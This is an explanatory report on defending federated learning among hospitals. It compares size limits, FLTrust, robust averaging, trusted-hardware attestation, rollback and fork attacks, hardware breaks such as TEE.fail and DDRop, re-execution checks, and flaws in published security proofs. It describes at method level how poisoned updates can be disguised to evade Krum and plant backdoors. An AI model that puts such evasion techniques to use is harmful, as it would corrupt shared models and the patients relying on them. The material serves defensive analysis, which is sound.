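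Computing time is a greater obstacle for ACORN. A participant with 250,000 weights needed just under 80 seconds on a laptop to prove that every entry was within its limit. If the time grows in proportion to the number of weights, the proof for a model with 10 million weights would take nearly an hour per round.

### What a size limit achieves

Without a limit, an update of size 1,000 moves the simple average of five hospitals by about 200. If every update must have a size of at most $B$, the most E can do is replace its honest update $u_E$ with a false one, $u'_E$, that points in the opposite direction. The average then moves by at most

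$$\frac{\lVert u'_E - u_E \rVert}{n} \leq \frac{2B}{n}$$

With five hospitals and a limit of 1, E can shift the average by up to 0.4. This is large compared with the average of the five honest updates, which has a size of only about 0.45 if each update has size 1 and they point in unrelated directions (at right angles to each other). E can therefore cancel much of a round's progress and push in the same direction again in the next round. With 1,000 phones, the same limit reduces one participant's influence to 0.002.

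Size limits on updates work well against model replacement, which depends on very large ones. Bell and colleagues review tests in which limits also weakened other attacks, but they cite the warning in RoFL that a limit is "not a silver bullet". Attacks on rare kinds of input can still succeed if the attacker repeats them in every round. This matters to hospitals because members with hardly any patients who have a rare condition send updates that do little to counteract a backdoor targeting it.

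An attacker who knows the limit on update size can scale its update to match. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that poisoned data remained effective against size limits only if a large share of participants, for example 10%, were malicious. In a consortium of five, one malicious member makes up 20% of the participants.

### Testing what an update does

A small false update can still make the model worse, so some defences examine an update's effect instead of its size. In FLTrust, the server trains on its own small set of clean records and compares each participant's update with the one this training produces. The server gives more weight to updates that point in a similar direction and none to those that point the opposite way, and it rescales all the updates to the same size.

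Perifanis and Pavlidis tested FLTrust with a server that held 1,000 clean sketches. With three attackers, FLTrust reduced the backdoor's success rate from 22% to 1.8%. With five, it reduced the rate from 31% to 4%, although the rate was still rising slowly at the end of training. The server never excluded an attacker completely, because most of the attackers' data was genuine and their updates largely agreed with the server's own. When all ten participants were malicious, FLTrust gave almost no protection. The method also requires a server that sees every update and has suitable clean data.

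*SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) avoids both requirements by using secure multi-party computation. A committee of servers receives the updates and some of the participants' test data in secret-shared form. The servers can then compute, for example, how well A's model performs on B's patients, without seeing the model or the patient data, and weight A's update accordingly. In tests against an attacker who knew the defence, SLVR outperformed earlier methods by up to 50%.

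The test data can change with the membership, so if a hospital from another region joins, the test data can include its patients. A fixed public dataset might make that hospital's updates look wrong. But a malicious member can also submit false test data to make other hospitals' updates look bad. Choi and colleagues assume that more than half the committee is honest and that only a small fraction of participants, such as 10%, is corrupt, which one corrupt hospital in a group of five would exceed.

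Accuracy checks are also a poor defence against backdoors. B's test scans do not contain the attacker's white mark, so a model with a backdoor performs well on them. Choi and colleagues mainly studied attacks meant to make the model worse, so their results are not evidence of protection against hidden triggers.

### Averages that ignore outliers

Robust averaging replaces the ordinary average with a rule that is less sensitive to extreme values. The median takes the middle value for each weight. The trimmed mean removes the highest and lowest values, as many on each side as there may be attackers, and averages the rest. Krum compares whole updates and uses only the one closest to its nearest neighbours.

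For the example weight, with one possible attacker, the rules give these results. Hospitals A to D always send 0.2, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.3:

| E sends | Average | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8, its honest update | 0 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.3 |
| −1,000 | −199.84 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.3 |
| 0.39, a false update | 0.24 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

All three robust rules stop the crude attack in the second row. But each gives the same result in both rows, so E's honest update of −0.8 has no more influence than a false one of −1,000. The rules cannot distinguish an unusual hospital from an attacker, so if E's patients differ from everyone else's, the model learns little from them.

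In the last row, E disguises its false update. The other four updates have an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of about 0.19, so E adds the two and sends 0.39. This is within the range of the honest updates, and Krum even selects it. The Little Is Enough attack uses this idea, with the attacker estimating the average and spread from data it controls. Small shifts like this in each weight, repeated over many rounds, can do considerable damage.

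Krum can lower accuracy even without an attack. In a comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues, a model trained by 1,000 participants with unevenly distributed images reached 86.6% accuracy with plain averaging but only 46.9% with Krum. The median reached 84.2%, and the trimmed mean matched plain averaging. Multi-Krum, a variant that averages several selected updates, reached 86.2%. But to average $c$ updates when $m$ of $n$ participants are malicious, it needs $n - c > 2m + 2$. With one attacker, it can average up to five updates from ten participants, but five participants are too few to satisfy the condition for any $c$.

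These rules also need an honest majority. If three of five hospitals send the same false number, that number is the median. The usual assumption, according to *Hammer and Anvil* (2025), is that at most $\lfloor (n-1)/2 \rfloor$ participants are malicious, which is two out of five. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, Krum kept the backdoor's success close to zero when fewer than half the participants had poisoned data, and failed above that. A shared supplier of bad data could push a consortium past this threshold even if every member is honest.

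Chen and colleagues' defense, FedGraph, looks for participants whose updates are too similar instead of outliers. They argue that honest updates to a language model vary widely, while attackers who plant the same backdoor send similar ones. FedGraph identified malicious participants with 95.5% accuracy and wrongly flagged 2.3% of honest ones. The paper's abstract reports attack success rates consistently below 10%, but its results include several between 15% and 21%, and higher ones for attacks that make the model misjudge the tone of a text.

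This approach looks for similar updates, so it should be weaker in a small consortium, where an attacker may be acting alone. *XFED* (2026) reports that FoolsGold, an older defence that also looks for similar updates, performed poorly with few attackers and better with more. *Defending the Edge* (2025) found that backdoors still worked more than 60% of the time under FoolsGold in a simulated consortium of ten.

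Combining robust averaging with hidden updates is possible but takes a lot of computation. Lesaignoux and colleagues mention systems that run rules like Multi-Krum on secret shares, or compare the directions of encrypted updates. Their own design instead lets the server see every update. The server excludes updates that point in a different direction from the average, then proves to everyone else that it applied the rule and added up the rest correctly. The proofs took minutes to generate and verify, and accuracy fell by less than 4% on average under the attacks they tried. Hospitals could use this design if they trust the coordinator to see their updates but not to compute the result correctly. If they want to hide their updates from everyone, a size limit is much easier to enforce than a robust averaging rule.

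### How realistic are the attackers?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that much of the research on poisoning exaggerates the danger, because it assumes attackers control 20% to 50% of participants. Controlling a quarter of the users of Google's phone keyboard would take about 250 million phones, which would cost over $6 billion at their assumed price of $25 each. They consider 0.1% a realistic share for attackers who can only feed false data to the training program, and 0.01% for those who take over the program itself.

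At these levels, plain averaging withstood false data fairly well. Attackers who controlled 0.01% of the programs lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points on one dataset and by 9 and 10 points on two others, though another passage of the paper gives the 10-point drop as 2 points. The paper calls plain averaging "highly robust", which hardly fits a drop of 9 points. Its case for simple defences is stronger, because with a size limit, attacks usually lowered accuracy by less than 1 point even when 1% of participants were malicious.

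*On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) tested four backdoor attacks with 10% of participants malicious. The attacks' success depended strongly on the size of the honest participants' training steps, and larger steps also made the backdoor easier to unlearn. A high success rate in one study may therefore partly reflect settings that happened to suit the attack.

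But the reassuring results for phones depend on random selection. One of Shejwalkar's experiments had 34,000 participants. If three of them are malicious and the server picks 50 at random for each round, an attacker takes part in only about two of 500 rounds. In a consortium of five hospitals, all five take part in every round, and a single malicious hospital makes up 20% of the participants, which is already in the range that Shejwalkar and colleagues call unrealistic for phones. *XFED* tested an attack against one robust rule and found that its impact on the model's accuracy rose from 22 points with 5% malicious participants to 73 points with 20%. That test simulated 10,000 devices, so the figures do not transfer directly to hospitals.

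Shejwalkar and colleagues consider false-update attacks impractical when the participants are organisations such as hospitals, because the members have contracts and professionally maintained software, and because an intruder would have to stay in a member's systems throughout the training. This is a good reason to expect such attacks to be rare, but the researchers did not test what would happen if one occurred.

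One study simulated false data in a group of 50 organisations and found no effect, even when all the bad records were at one organisation. The 49 honest members diluted the damage, but a consortium of five would have only four honest members to do so. The study also covers only attacks that lower general accuracy. According to its appendix, simple mislabelling can plant a backdoor despite advanced defences, so even the study's most favourable result for organisations gives no assurance against backdoors.

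## Can trusted hardware or re-running the work replace trust in the parties?

A proof that hospital E's update is small does not show that E produced it by training a model. A proof that the server added correctly does not show that it sent every hospital the same model. Trusted hardware addresses both gaps by letting one party check which program another is running. Another option is to have someone else repeat the work and compare the results.

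### What attestation proves

A trusted execution environment is a processor feature that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and encrypts its memory. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that this separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from whoever controls the data. If the hospitals' server adds up the updates inside such an environment, the server's operator should see only the total.

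The hospitals need evidence of this before they send anything. Remote attestation provides it in five steps:

1. The hospitals agree on a program, inspect its source code and compute a hash of the finished version.
2. The server starts the program, and the processor computes a hash of the code it loads, known as the measurement.
3. Inside the protected memory, the program generates a key pair for receiving data.
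4. The processor signs a statement containing the measurement, the program's public key and a random number that shows the statement is new. The chip's manufacturer vouches for the signing key.
5. Hospital A checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificate, compares the measurement with the agreed hash, and encrypts its update with the public key from the statement.

*PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes a system that collects statistics from phones and adds a check of the settings the program started with. The right program with the wrong settings could, for example, publish a sum over a single hospital.

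Attestation can also stop a server from sending hospitals different models, if the agreed program distributes them. But it does not prove that the program is free of errors or that the hospitals' updates come from real scans. It also does not establish which machine is at the other end of the connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on combining attestation with TLS, the usual protocol for encrypted connections. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the signed statement to the connection, and none prevented an attack in which a client checks a legitimate server, then encrypts its data for a malicious one.

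### A server that has to remember

An attested program can add noise to the total for participants, who cannot rely on an ordinary server to do it. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) studies a training method that provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the results reveal about any one participant. The method needs less noise than simpler ones because the noise in each round depends on the noise in earlier rounds, so the server has to remember the earlier noise and who took part in each round.

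A protected program loses its memory when the machine crashes, so it can encrypt its state and store it on an ordinary disk, which is called sealing. The operator can't read or change the sealed file but can copy it. The operator can then load an old copy (a rollback) or start two programs from the same file (a fork).

Suppose the sealed state fixes the noise for the next round at 5. The operator starts two copies of the program. The first receives hospital A's update of 8 and zeros from participants the operator controls, and outputs 13. The second receives only zeros and outputs 5. The operator subtracts 5 from 13 to get A's update. Attestation does not reveal the attack, because both copies run the agreed program on a genuine chip.

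Without sealing, a crash would end the training, and a malicious server could still pretend to crash and secretly continue with its own participants, which would reveal more about the noise in earlier rounds. A separate security chip could count the rounds, but an attacker can connect the program to a chip in another machine. Several protected machines could also keep copies of the state, but Takagi and Hasegawa object that such systems either require trust in most of the machines or cannot recover if most of them fail at once.

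The proposed solution is for participants to audit the server. After each round, the program signs a record that contains a hash of the previous record and names the auditors for the next round. Before the next sum, those auditors check the program's attestation and the latest record, and each signs only once for that record. If the operator starts a second copy from the same record, honest auditors refuse to sign again. The program picks the auditors at random, so the operator cannot fill the group with participants it controls.

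The same counting argument used for the signed lists of survivors sets the number of signatures required. Suppose the program chooses 129 auditors and needs 87 signatures. Two copies would need 174 signatures, so at least 45 auditors would have to sign twice. If 10% of all participants are corrupt, a random group of 129 contains only about 13 corrupt participants on average.

Takagi and Hasegawa calculate that 129 auditors per round are enough for 10 million participants and 10,000 rounds if 10% of participants are corrupt and 10% drop out. The probability of a successful fork over the whole training is then at most one in 100 million, as is the probability that dropouts interrupt an audit. The number of auditors needed rises quickly if many participants are unavailable, because the operator can then present a pool with a higher share of corrupt participants.

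An auditor receives 5,038 bytes and returns 64. A participant that contributes an update receives 5,194 extra bytes and sends 144. With 10 million participants, only about one in eight would ever have to audit. These figures cover message size, not running time. Takagi and Hasegawa built the program on Intel's SGX. Intel plans to phase out SGX in favour of its newer TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, but the method should also work on other trusted hardware.

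Five hospitals are too few for random selection, but all five can audit every round. If one may be corrupt, the program needs four signatures, so it can continue with one hospital offline.

### Google's deployed system

Google uses trusted hardware to train models for Gboard, its phone keyboard. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) presents the underlying design, and *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the working system. Phones no longer compute updates. They encrypt their training records and upload them to Google's servers, where protected programs do the training. The data leaves the phones, but since 2024 Google has defined federated learning by who controls the data and its use.

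Each upload comes with an access policy containing the complete training program and hashes of the software that runs it. A key service, which also runs in trusted hardware, gives the decryption key only to programs that the policy allows. Before uploading, the phone checks that both the policy and the key service's software appear in a public log. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same key service and explains that the log prevents Google from showing different phones different policies.

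The key service also prevents rollback by recording which results a program has released. Suppose a program saves its state after every round, publishes a model every 10 rounds and fails in round 206. It may restart from the state saved after any round from 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one. Otherwise it could publish the round 200 model again with different noise, and two noisy versions reveal more than one does. If the operator restarts the whole key service to erase this record, the decryption keys are lost too. An accident can therefore make the uploaded data unreadable. This is less serious for Google than for hospitals that need to resume a long training run, because phones can upload new records.

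In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, an English model performed as well as the existing one on the main measures of typing. Training took three weeks instead of two months, and the limit on what the model could reveal about a phone's data was three times as strict. A Japanese model used data collected from 17.8 million phones in six days, whereas the old system reached 8.5 million in 38 days. The largest model so far has 10 million weights, and Daly and colleagues expect that much larger ones may need graphics processors (GPUs). Suitable hardware exists, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes machines in which a client verifies the main processor and the GPU together.

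Cheu and colleagues assume that the chip's manufacturer does not collude with the operator. They also exclude side channels, which leak information indirectly, such as through how long a program takes or the pattern in which it reads memory.

### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have broken the protection of current server chips several times since 2025. Two attacks published that year, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, use a small device placed between the processor and its memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) attributes both to the chips always encrypting the same data at the same address in the same way. Fixing this would require new hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that TEE.fail can extract a key that Intel's attestation depends on. Someone with such a key can falsely attest that a program is running on protected hardware.

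In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues published *DDRop*, an attack that uses parts costing $159 and needs brief access to the machine. Their device discards data on its way to memory, so the processor later reads the old contents as if they were current. On Intel's TDX, they gave their own program the measurement of a trusted one, and it passed attestation. Their result contradicts the claim in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the hardware detects old data put back into memory.

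Other attacks need no device on the memory bus. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two on AMD's chips. Mior requires control of the server's firmware and hypervisor, the software that manages its virtual machines. The researchers read and changed protected memory in all 1,000 attempts and forged the measurement in signed statements, though they tested only one processor. With Skyfall, another team recovered a disk-encryption key from a protected test machine. The attack in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* also uses only software, and extracts the secret that one generation of AMD processors uses to derive its attestation keys.

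The manufacturers treat physical and software attacks differently. AMD says in its notice on TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), that it plans no countermeasures because physical attacks are outside what the product protects against. Intel (2025) takes the same position on Battering RAM and a similar attack, and advises users to check how well a machine is physically protected. By contrast, for Mior and Skyfall, AMD lists fixes dated August 2026 and planned to give server makers the remaining updates in November and December. When TEE.fail appeared in October 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that it had been used outside the laboratory.

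The exclusion of physical attacks is a serious gap here because the hospitals want protection from the server's operator. An operator with the machine in its own building can install such a device. The hospitals can reduce this risk by requiring the coordinator to rent the machine from a cloud company with no interest in the project, but they would then depend on that company's staff. According to Intel, owners can also use certificates to show which machines are theirs. The hospitals could list the permitted machines in their contract and reject statements from any other, which would make keys stolen from unlisted machines useless.

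Google has added a second layer of protection to some of its systems. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) say they expect researchers to find new side channels, so their system runs cryptographic secure aggregation inside trusted hardware. Individual contributions stay encrypted even there, so an attacker who breaks the hardware should still not see them. The same break could expose what people typed in the Gboard system, which has to decrypt individual records for training. The layered design computes only totals and similar statistics, but that is enough for hospitals that send updates, because they need only a sum.

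Trusted hardware could also check the hospitals. Daly and colleagues mention Intel's OpenFL, a framework that can run the training program in protected hardware at each participant, so the server knows which program produced an update. This would expose a hospital that skips training or enlarges its update afterwards. But each hospital has physical access to its own machine and could attack the hardware.

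### Repeating the work

When strangers train a model together over the internet, they cannot rely on contracts and may use many kinds of hardware. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes such a project, which trained a language model with 32 billion weights on a network anyone could join. Its tasks and scoring programs are public, so others can repeat a contributor's work and compare the results.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes how a referee with little computing power can find out which company is wrong when two companies repeat the same training and get different models. The client gets the correct result if at least one company is honest, whereas a majority vote would need most of them to be honest.

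Suppose the training takes 8,000 steps. Each company saves the state of the model every 400 steps and sends the referee hashes of these 20 states. If the hashes first differ at step 2,400, the companies repeat steps 2,001 to 2,400 and save the state every 20 steps. They then repeat the first 20-step stretch that ended in different states, saving every state. Each company has now repeated 420 steps, about 5% of the training, and the referee knows the exact step where they diverged. The companies then compare hashes of each operation within that step, such as one multiplication of two tables of numbers. The referee recomputes the first operation for which they report different results, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

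This works only if honest companies get exactly the same numbers, but different chips often produce different ones. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. If a machine keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. A machine that first adds 0.4 + 0.4 gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 then rounds to 101. Such a difference changes the hash completely, so an honest company could appear to have cheated. Arun and colleagues wrote a software library that fixes the order of the operations. It made training a model with a billion weights take about 60% longer on one type of GPU. With two companies, the total computation is then about 3.2 times that of an ordinary run.

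*TOPLOC* (2025) avoids the need for identical numbers by using fingerprints that tolerate small differences, though it covers running a finished model, not training one. While the model generates text, the provider stores a fingerprint of its internal values, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A checker then runs the same model on the finished text and compares the fingerprints. This is much faster than generating the text because the checker can process all the tokens at once. In tests, the method detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. However, the tolerance means that a dishonest provider could make small changes that only an exact comparison would catch.

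### Private data and proofs of training

Re-running a hospital's training does little to check it, because whoever re-runs it needs the hospital's scans. Verde's referee also has access to the training data. The hospitals could let an auditor re-run a few rounds on hospital A's premises, if A keeps the exact data, software and random choices from those rounds. Checking the server is easier, because several servers can repeat the addition on encrypted updates, as in Mario.

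A zero-knowledge proof of training would let A prove that it ran the agreed program on a fixed set of records without revealing them. Such proofs exist but are slow to generate. Arun and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that generating one takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the work it proves. They cite a time of about 15 minutes to prove a single training step. At that speed, a hospital that takes 10 steps in each of 200 rounds would need 500 hours, or about three weeks, for the proofs alone. This might be acceptable for a small, valuable model, but not for a large one.

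In methods that need less computation, the trainer saves intermediate models. A checker then either repeats only the steps that changed the weights most or tests whether the model has memorised the data it was supposedly just trained on. Arun and colleagues point out that these methods lack rigorous guarantees and that researchers have demonstrated practical attacks on them.

With every one of these methods, the hospitals still have to trust each other to use genuine scans. They also depend on the following parties:

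| Method | Whom the hospitals still have to trust |
|---|---|
| Attested program on the server | The chip's manufacturer, everyone who can physically reach the machine or control its firmware, and whoever inspected the program |
| The same, with audits by participants | The same parties, and enough of the auditors |
| Secure aggregation inside trusted hardware | Enough of the participants who share the decryption key, with the hardware as a second barrier |
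| Repetition with a referee | At least one of the companies that do the work, and the referee; for privacy, all of them |
| Fingerprints of a model's output | Whoever checks them |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Nobody, as far as the calculation is concerned |

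## How should claims about the security of federated learning be tested?

Every way of securing federated learning leaves the hospitals with somebody they have to trust. If a supplier offers them a system that is "secure against malicious parties", they need to find out who that is. The first two questions below sum up the threat model, and the other three concern the proof and the measurements:

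1. Which parties may deviate from the protocol, how many of them, and may they collude?
2. Does the claim cover privacy, correctness or availability?
3. What has to be in place before the protocol starts?
4. Does the proof cover one sum, one round or the whole training?
5. Did the developers measure the same version that they proved secure?

The answers are usually in the theorem and the definitions before it, and rarely in the abstract. Where no proof applies, the hospitals have to rely on simulated attacks, which are weaker evidence than a proof and easy to run badly.

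### Who may deviate

Bonawitz and colleagues give three threat models for their 2017 protocol, each with its own minimum threshold (the number of participants whose shares are needed to recover a secret). For five hospitals, the minimum is 1 if only hospitals may be malicious, 3 if only the server may be, and 4 if the server may collude with hospitals. A supplier could truthfully call a system with a threshold of 3 secure against malicious parties, even though a server colluding with one hospital can defeat it. The hospitals should therefore ask for the threshold and the size of the largest coalition the system withstands.

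Some papers also use "malicious" for attackers who do very little. Costa and colleagues, for example, use it for participants who only intercept messages. The label matters less than what the theorem allows the attacker to do.

### Which property the claim covers

*Distributed HDMM* (Sedimo, Lashua and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for answering statistical queries, such as how many people of each age live in each region, without collecting anyone's records. Each participant adds a little random noise to its own figures, and a secure aggregation protocol gives the server the noisy total. The system protects only privacy against a malicious server that colludes with a limited fraction of the participants, so the server can still publish a false answer.

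Sedimo and colleagues acknowledge this and call their definition weaker than the traditional one. They defend it on the grounds that a company collecting statistics from its customers wants correct answers for its own business, while the customers mainly want protection from the company. This defense is reasonable for a company and its customers, but less so for five hospitals that all depend on the result and whose coordinator may compete with some of them. It also doesn't cover an intruder on the server, who has no interest in correct answers.

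The draft internet standards for private statistics separate privacy from the reliability of the result more clearly. *DAP* (Geoghegan, 2026) describes a protocol under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force. Participants split their values between two servers, which check that each value is valid without seeing it. Privacy holds if at least one server is honest, but the total is reliable only if both are, because either server can change it by any amount or block it by refusing to respond.

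*Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026) specifies the cryptography that this protocol uses. An earlier paper of the same title (Davis, Patton and colleagues, 2023) analysed that type of cryptography with formal security proofs.

People can also easily confuse checking that a value is valid with checking that it is true. In Geoghegan's example, a survey of people's heights accepts only values between 80 and 250 cm. This check rejects a claim of 400 cm but accepts 250 cm from someone who is 170 cm tall. Sedimo and colleagues write that adding such checks to their system would guarantee the correctness of participants' inputs, but the checks would guarantee only that the inputs are within a range.

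### What has to be in place beforehand

Security proofs often assume that a setup step was done correctly, such as distributing genuine public keys. In Geoghegan's protocol, the two servers share a secret key for checking participants' values. A participant who learns this key can make an invalid value pass the check. A crafted key may also reveal a participant's value during the check, so the servers should fix the key before any values arrive. The draft suggests computing it from the task's identifier and a secret the servers agreed on earlier. The hospitals would have to ask the operators whether they do this, since the security proofs assume it.

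Another common assumption is that every participant receives the same message. In the system of Sedimo and colleagues, the server first sends participants a matrix, a table of numbers they use to convert their records into the values to be added up. Each participant calculates how much one record could change these values and adds noise in proportion. Sedimo and colleagues conclude that privacy is preserved even if a malicious server chooses the matrix.

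That conclusion depends on all participants having the same matrix. Suppose the five hospitals use this system, and each adds a fifth of the noise variance that the total needs. Under the protocol, the server should broadcast the matrix, but a malicious server could send hospital A a normal matrix and the others a matrix of zeros. The other four calculate that no record can change their values, so they add no noise, and their contributions are all zero. The server receives A's figures with only a fifth of the intended noise variance. This hypothetical attack works like gradient suppression, and the hospitals could prevent it by comparing hashes of the matrix.

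### One sum or the whole training

Bonawitz and colleagues prove that malicious participants learn nothing about the others' updates as long as the server is honest, whatever the threshold. The theorem is correct, because the protocol sends the sum only to the server, but it covers only one step of federated training. Hospital E can still work out the average update from the new model, as in the attack on film reviews.

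Totals from several rounds can reveal more about a participant than a single total. *Dealing Doubt* (2024), a survey of threat models for gradient inversion, describes an attack that uses the record of which rounds a participant joined to separate its updates from the totals. For example, if the total is 10 with all five hospitals and 14 in the next round without hospital E, and the other four updates have hardly changed, E's update was about −4.

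Geoghegan's protocol limits such comparisons for statistics. The servers may count each report only once and release each batch's total only once, and only if the batch is large enough. These rules protect a hospital less in federated learning, because it sends a new but often similar update in every round. The hospitals could cancel every round in which a participant is missing, but then a single lost connection would stop the training.

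A minimum batch size protects participants only if the reports in a batch come from different participants. Geoghegan warns that a malicious server might fill a batch with reports from one participant, and recommends that each server check how many participants contributed to each batch.

### An error in a published proof

A theorem can cover the right parties and property and still have a faulty proof. VeriFL, a 2021 protocol, lets participants check the server's total. Guo, who co-wrote the original paper, reports an error in its security proof and repairs the protocol in *Fixing Issues and Achieving Maliciously Secure Verifiable Aggregation in "VeriFL"* (2022).

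In the original version, each participant reveals a hash of its update, and anyone can combine these hashes into the hash of the total. A small example shows how this works. Let the hash of a number $x$ be $2^x$ modulo 101. The five updates of 8, −3, 6, 3 and −4 then have the hashes 54, 38, 64, 8 and 19. Multiplied together modulo 101, these give 14, which is also the hash of 10:

$$54 \cdot 38 \cdot 64 \cdot 8 \cdot 19 \equiv 14 \equiv 2^{10} \pmod{101}$$

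The total of 10 therefore passes the check. But the same update always produces the same hash, so anyone who suspects that A's update is 8 can compute $2^8$, get 54 and confirm the guess. With the large numbers used in a real system, nobody knows a practical way to calculate an update from its hash, but testing guesses remains easy. Guessing works only when an update has few possible values, so an update with thousands of unpredictable entries is safe from it. A malicious server might be able to reduce the number of possible values through its choice of model.

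The original proof failed for the same reason. The simulator does not know A's update, so it cannot produce the hash that A would reveal. An observer could therefore tell the forged messages from real ones.

In the repaired version, participants hash their masked updates. With the masks from the earlier example, the hospitals send 86, 87, 69, 55 and 14, which add up to 11 modulo 100. A's hash is now $2^{86}$, or 23, and the five hashes multiply to 28, which is $2^{11}$, so the hospitals can check the masked total. (The sum can be taken modulo 100 because powers of 2 modulo 101 repeat every 100 steps.) They reveal the second masks only after this check, and subtract their sum, 1, to get 10. They have committed to the seeds of these masks in advance, so nobody can change the total by naming a different mask at the end. Nobody can use A's hash to test guesses about its update any more, because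 the masks that A shares with the other hospitals stay secret.

Guo proves that the repaired protocol withstands a malicious server colluding with fewer than $\min(t,\, 2t - n)$ of the $n$ participants. With five hospitals and a threshold $t$ of 4, the proof holds if up to two hospitals collude with the server. Guo also lists what the proof does not cover, including false updates and anything the total reveals. A participant can also make the total wrap around. If the hospitals calculate modulo 100 and read results from 50 to 99 as negative numbers, hospital E can send 45 when the others' updates add up to 14. The total is then 59, which they read as −41.

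Guo's protocol checks several totals together, so the hospitals may also discover a false total late. If they check every 20 rounds, a malicious server can send out false totals until the next check, and the hospitals may have to discard 20 rounds of training.

Computer-checked proofs, which helped Dorner and colleagues find their own error, would make errors like the one in VeriFL less likely. But a computer checks only whether the theorem follows from the definitions, so it would not detect that a definition leaves out who chooses the model.

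### Whether the developers measured what they proved

The conference paper by Bonawitz and colleagues contains a full proof for the semi-honest variant and refers readers to a longer version for the malicious one. The benchmarks also cover only the semi-honest variant. The prototype has no directory of public keys, no signatures and no round in which participants compare their lists of survivors. In a test across distant data centres with 1,000 participants, the server took about 28 seconds to compute a sum of 100,000 entries, and each participant transferred 1.15 MB. These figures don't measure how well the protocol stops a lying server, because the prototype has no defence against one.

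Bonawitz and colleagues expect the missing parts to increase data transfer and running time only slightly. This is plausible for data transfer. In the malicious variant, each of 1,000 participants receives about 2,000 signatures, because every other participant signs both its keys and its list of survivors. At a typical 64 bytes each, the signatures add about 0.13 MB, or 11%. The effect on running time is harder to estimate because participants must also verify the signatures, and the server has to wait once more for the slowest phone.

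Sedimo and colleagues measured both variants of a later aggregation protocol inside their query system, averaging five simulated runs on one machine:

| Participants | Computation per participant, semi-honest | Computation per participant, malicious | Total time, semi-honest | Total time, malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 s | 0.14 s | 2.8 s | 2.9 s |
| 1,000 | 0.08 s | 0.66 s | 4.4 s | 8.2 s |
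| 3,000 | 0.09 s | 2.4 s | 8.3 s | 41.8 s |

Malicious security added almost no time with 100 participants, but with 3,000 the process took five times as long. Because the protocols differ, these figures do not show what Bonawitz and colleagues would have measured, but they do show that an overhead that is small at one scale can be large at another. Five hospitals would exchange only a handful of signatures per round, so they have hardly any reason to choose the semi-honest variant of such a protocol.

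The code can also differ from the proof. Sedimo and colleagues' paper gives two formulas for the variance of each participant's noise. In the explanatory text, the variance is proportional to $\theta$, the fraction of participants that may be corrupt. In the algorithm and the proof, it is proportional to $1/(1-\theta)$, with the same remaining factors. If a programmer used the first formula and $\theta$ was 10%, participants would add only 9% of the required variance. If $\theta$ was zero, they would add no noise. The paper's code is public, so users can check which formula it contains.

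### What failed attacks can show

A proof covers every attack that its definition allows, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, while a test covers only the attacks that somebody ran. Even those test results are uncertain. If an attack fails on 50 randomly chosen scans, it could still work on up to about 6% of all scans (at 95% confidence). But a proof gives no assurance outside its definition. A proof about aggregation, for example, does not cover whether a crafted model would extract a patient's scan, so the hospitals need to test for that.

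Many tests of gradient inversion have been unrealistic. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, found that such attacks work under ideal conditions and with extra assumptions, but have inherent limitations against practical training. According to *Dealing Doubt*, many semi-honest attacks need information that a server is unlikely to have, such as statistics about the batch of records, and often work only if a participant sends its gradient after a single training step. Attacks by malicious parties were generally much more successful, but the researchers had tested all of them on data distributed identically across participants. Patients differ between hospitals, so it is unclear how far those results apply there.

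A finding that attacks fail is useful only if the testers tried hard enough to make them succeed. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* concludes that a semi-honest server is unlikely to reconstruct images from modern models. To try to rule out failures caused by a badly run attack, the paper repeats each attack from different random starting points and uses a search program to find the settings that produce the best images. Repetition matters because the attack is a search that can get stuck. If it succeeds from one starting point in ten, a single attempt misses the weakness 90% of the time, while 30 attempts miss it only 4% of the time. These checks make the negative result more convincing, but only for a semi-honest server.

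Testers must also adapt the attack to the defence. In the earlier example with two pixels, the gradients were 6 and 10 for the weights and 2 for the bias, and dividing by the bias gradient gave pixel values of 3 and 5. Suppose hospital A shrinks its update to a total size of 1 before sending it, so the server receives 0.51, 0.85 and 0.17. An attack that searches for a scan with exactly these gradients may fail, which would make the shrinking look like an effective defence. But an attacker who knows about the shrinking can still divide by the bias gradient and get 3 and 5, because shrinking all three numbers by the same factor leaves their ratios unchanged.

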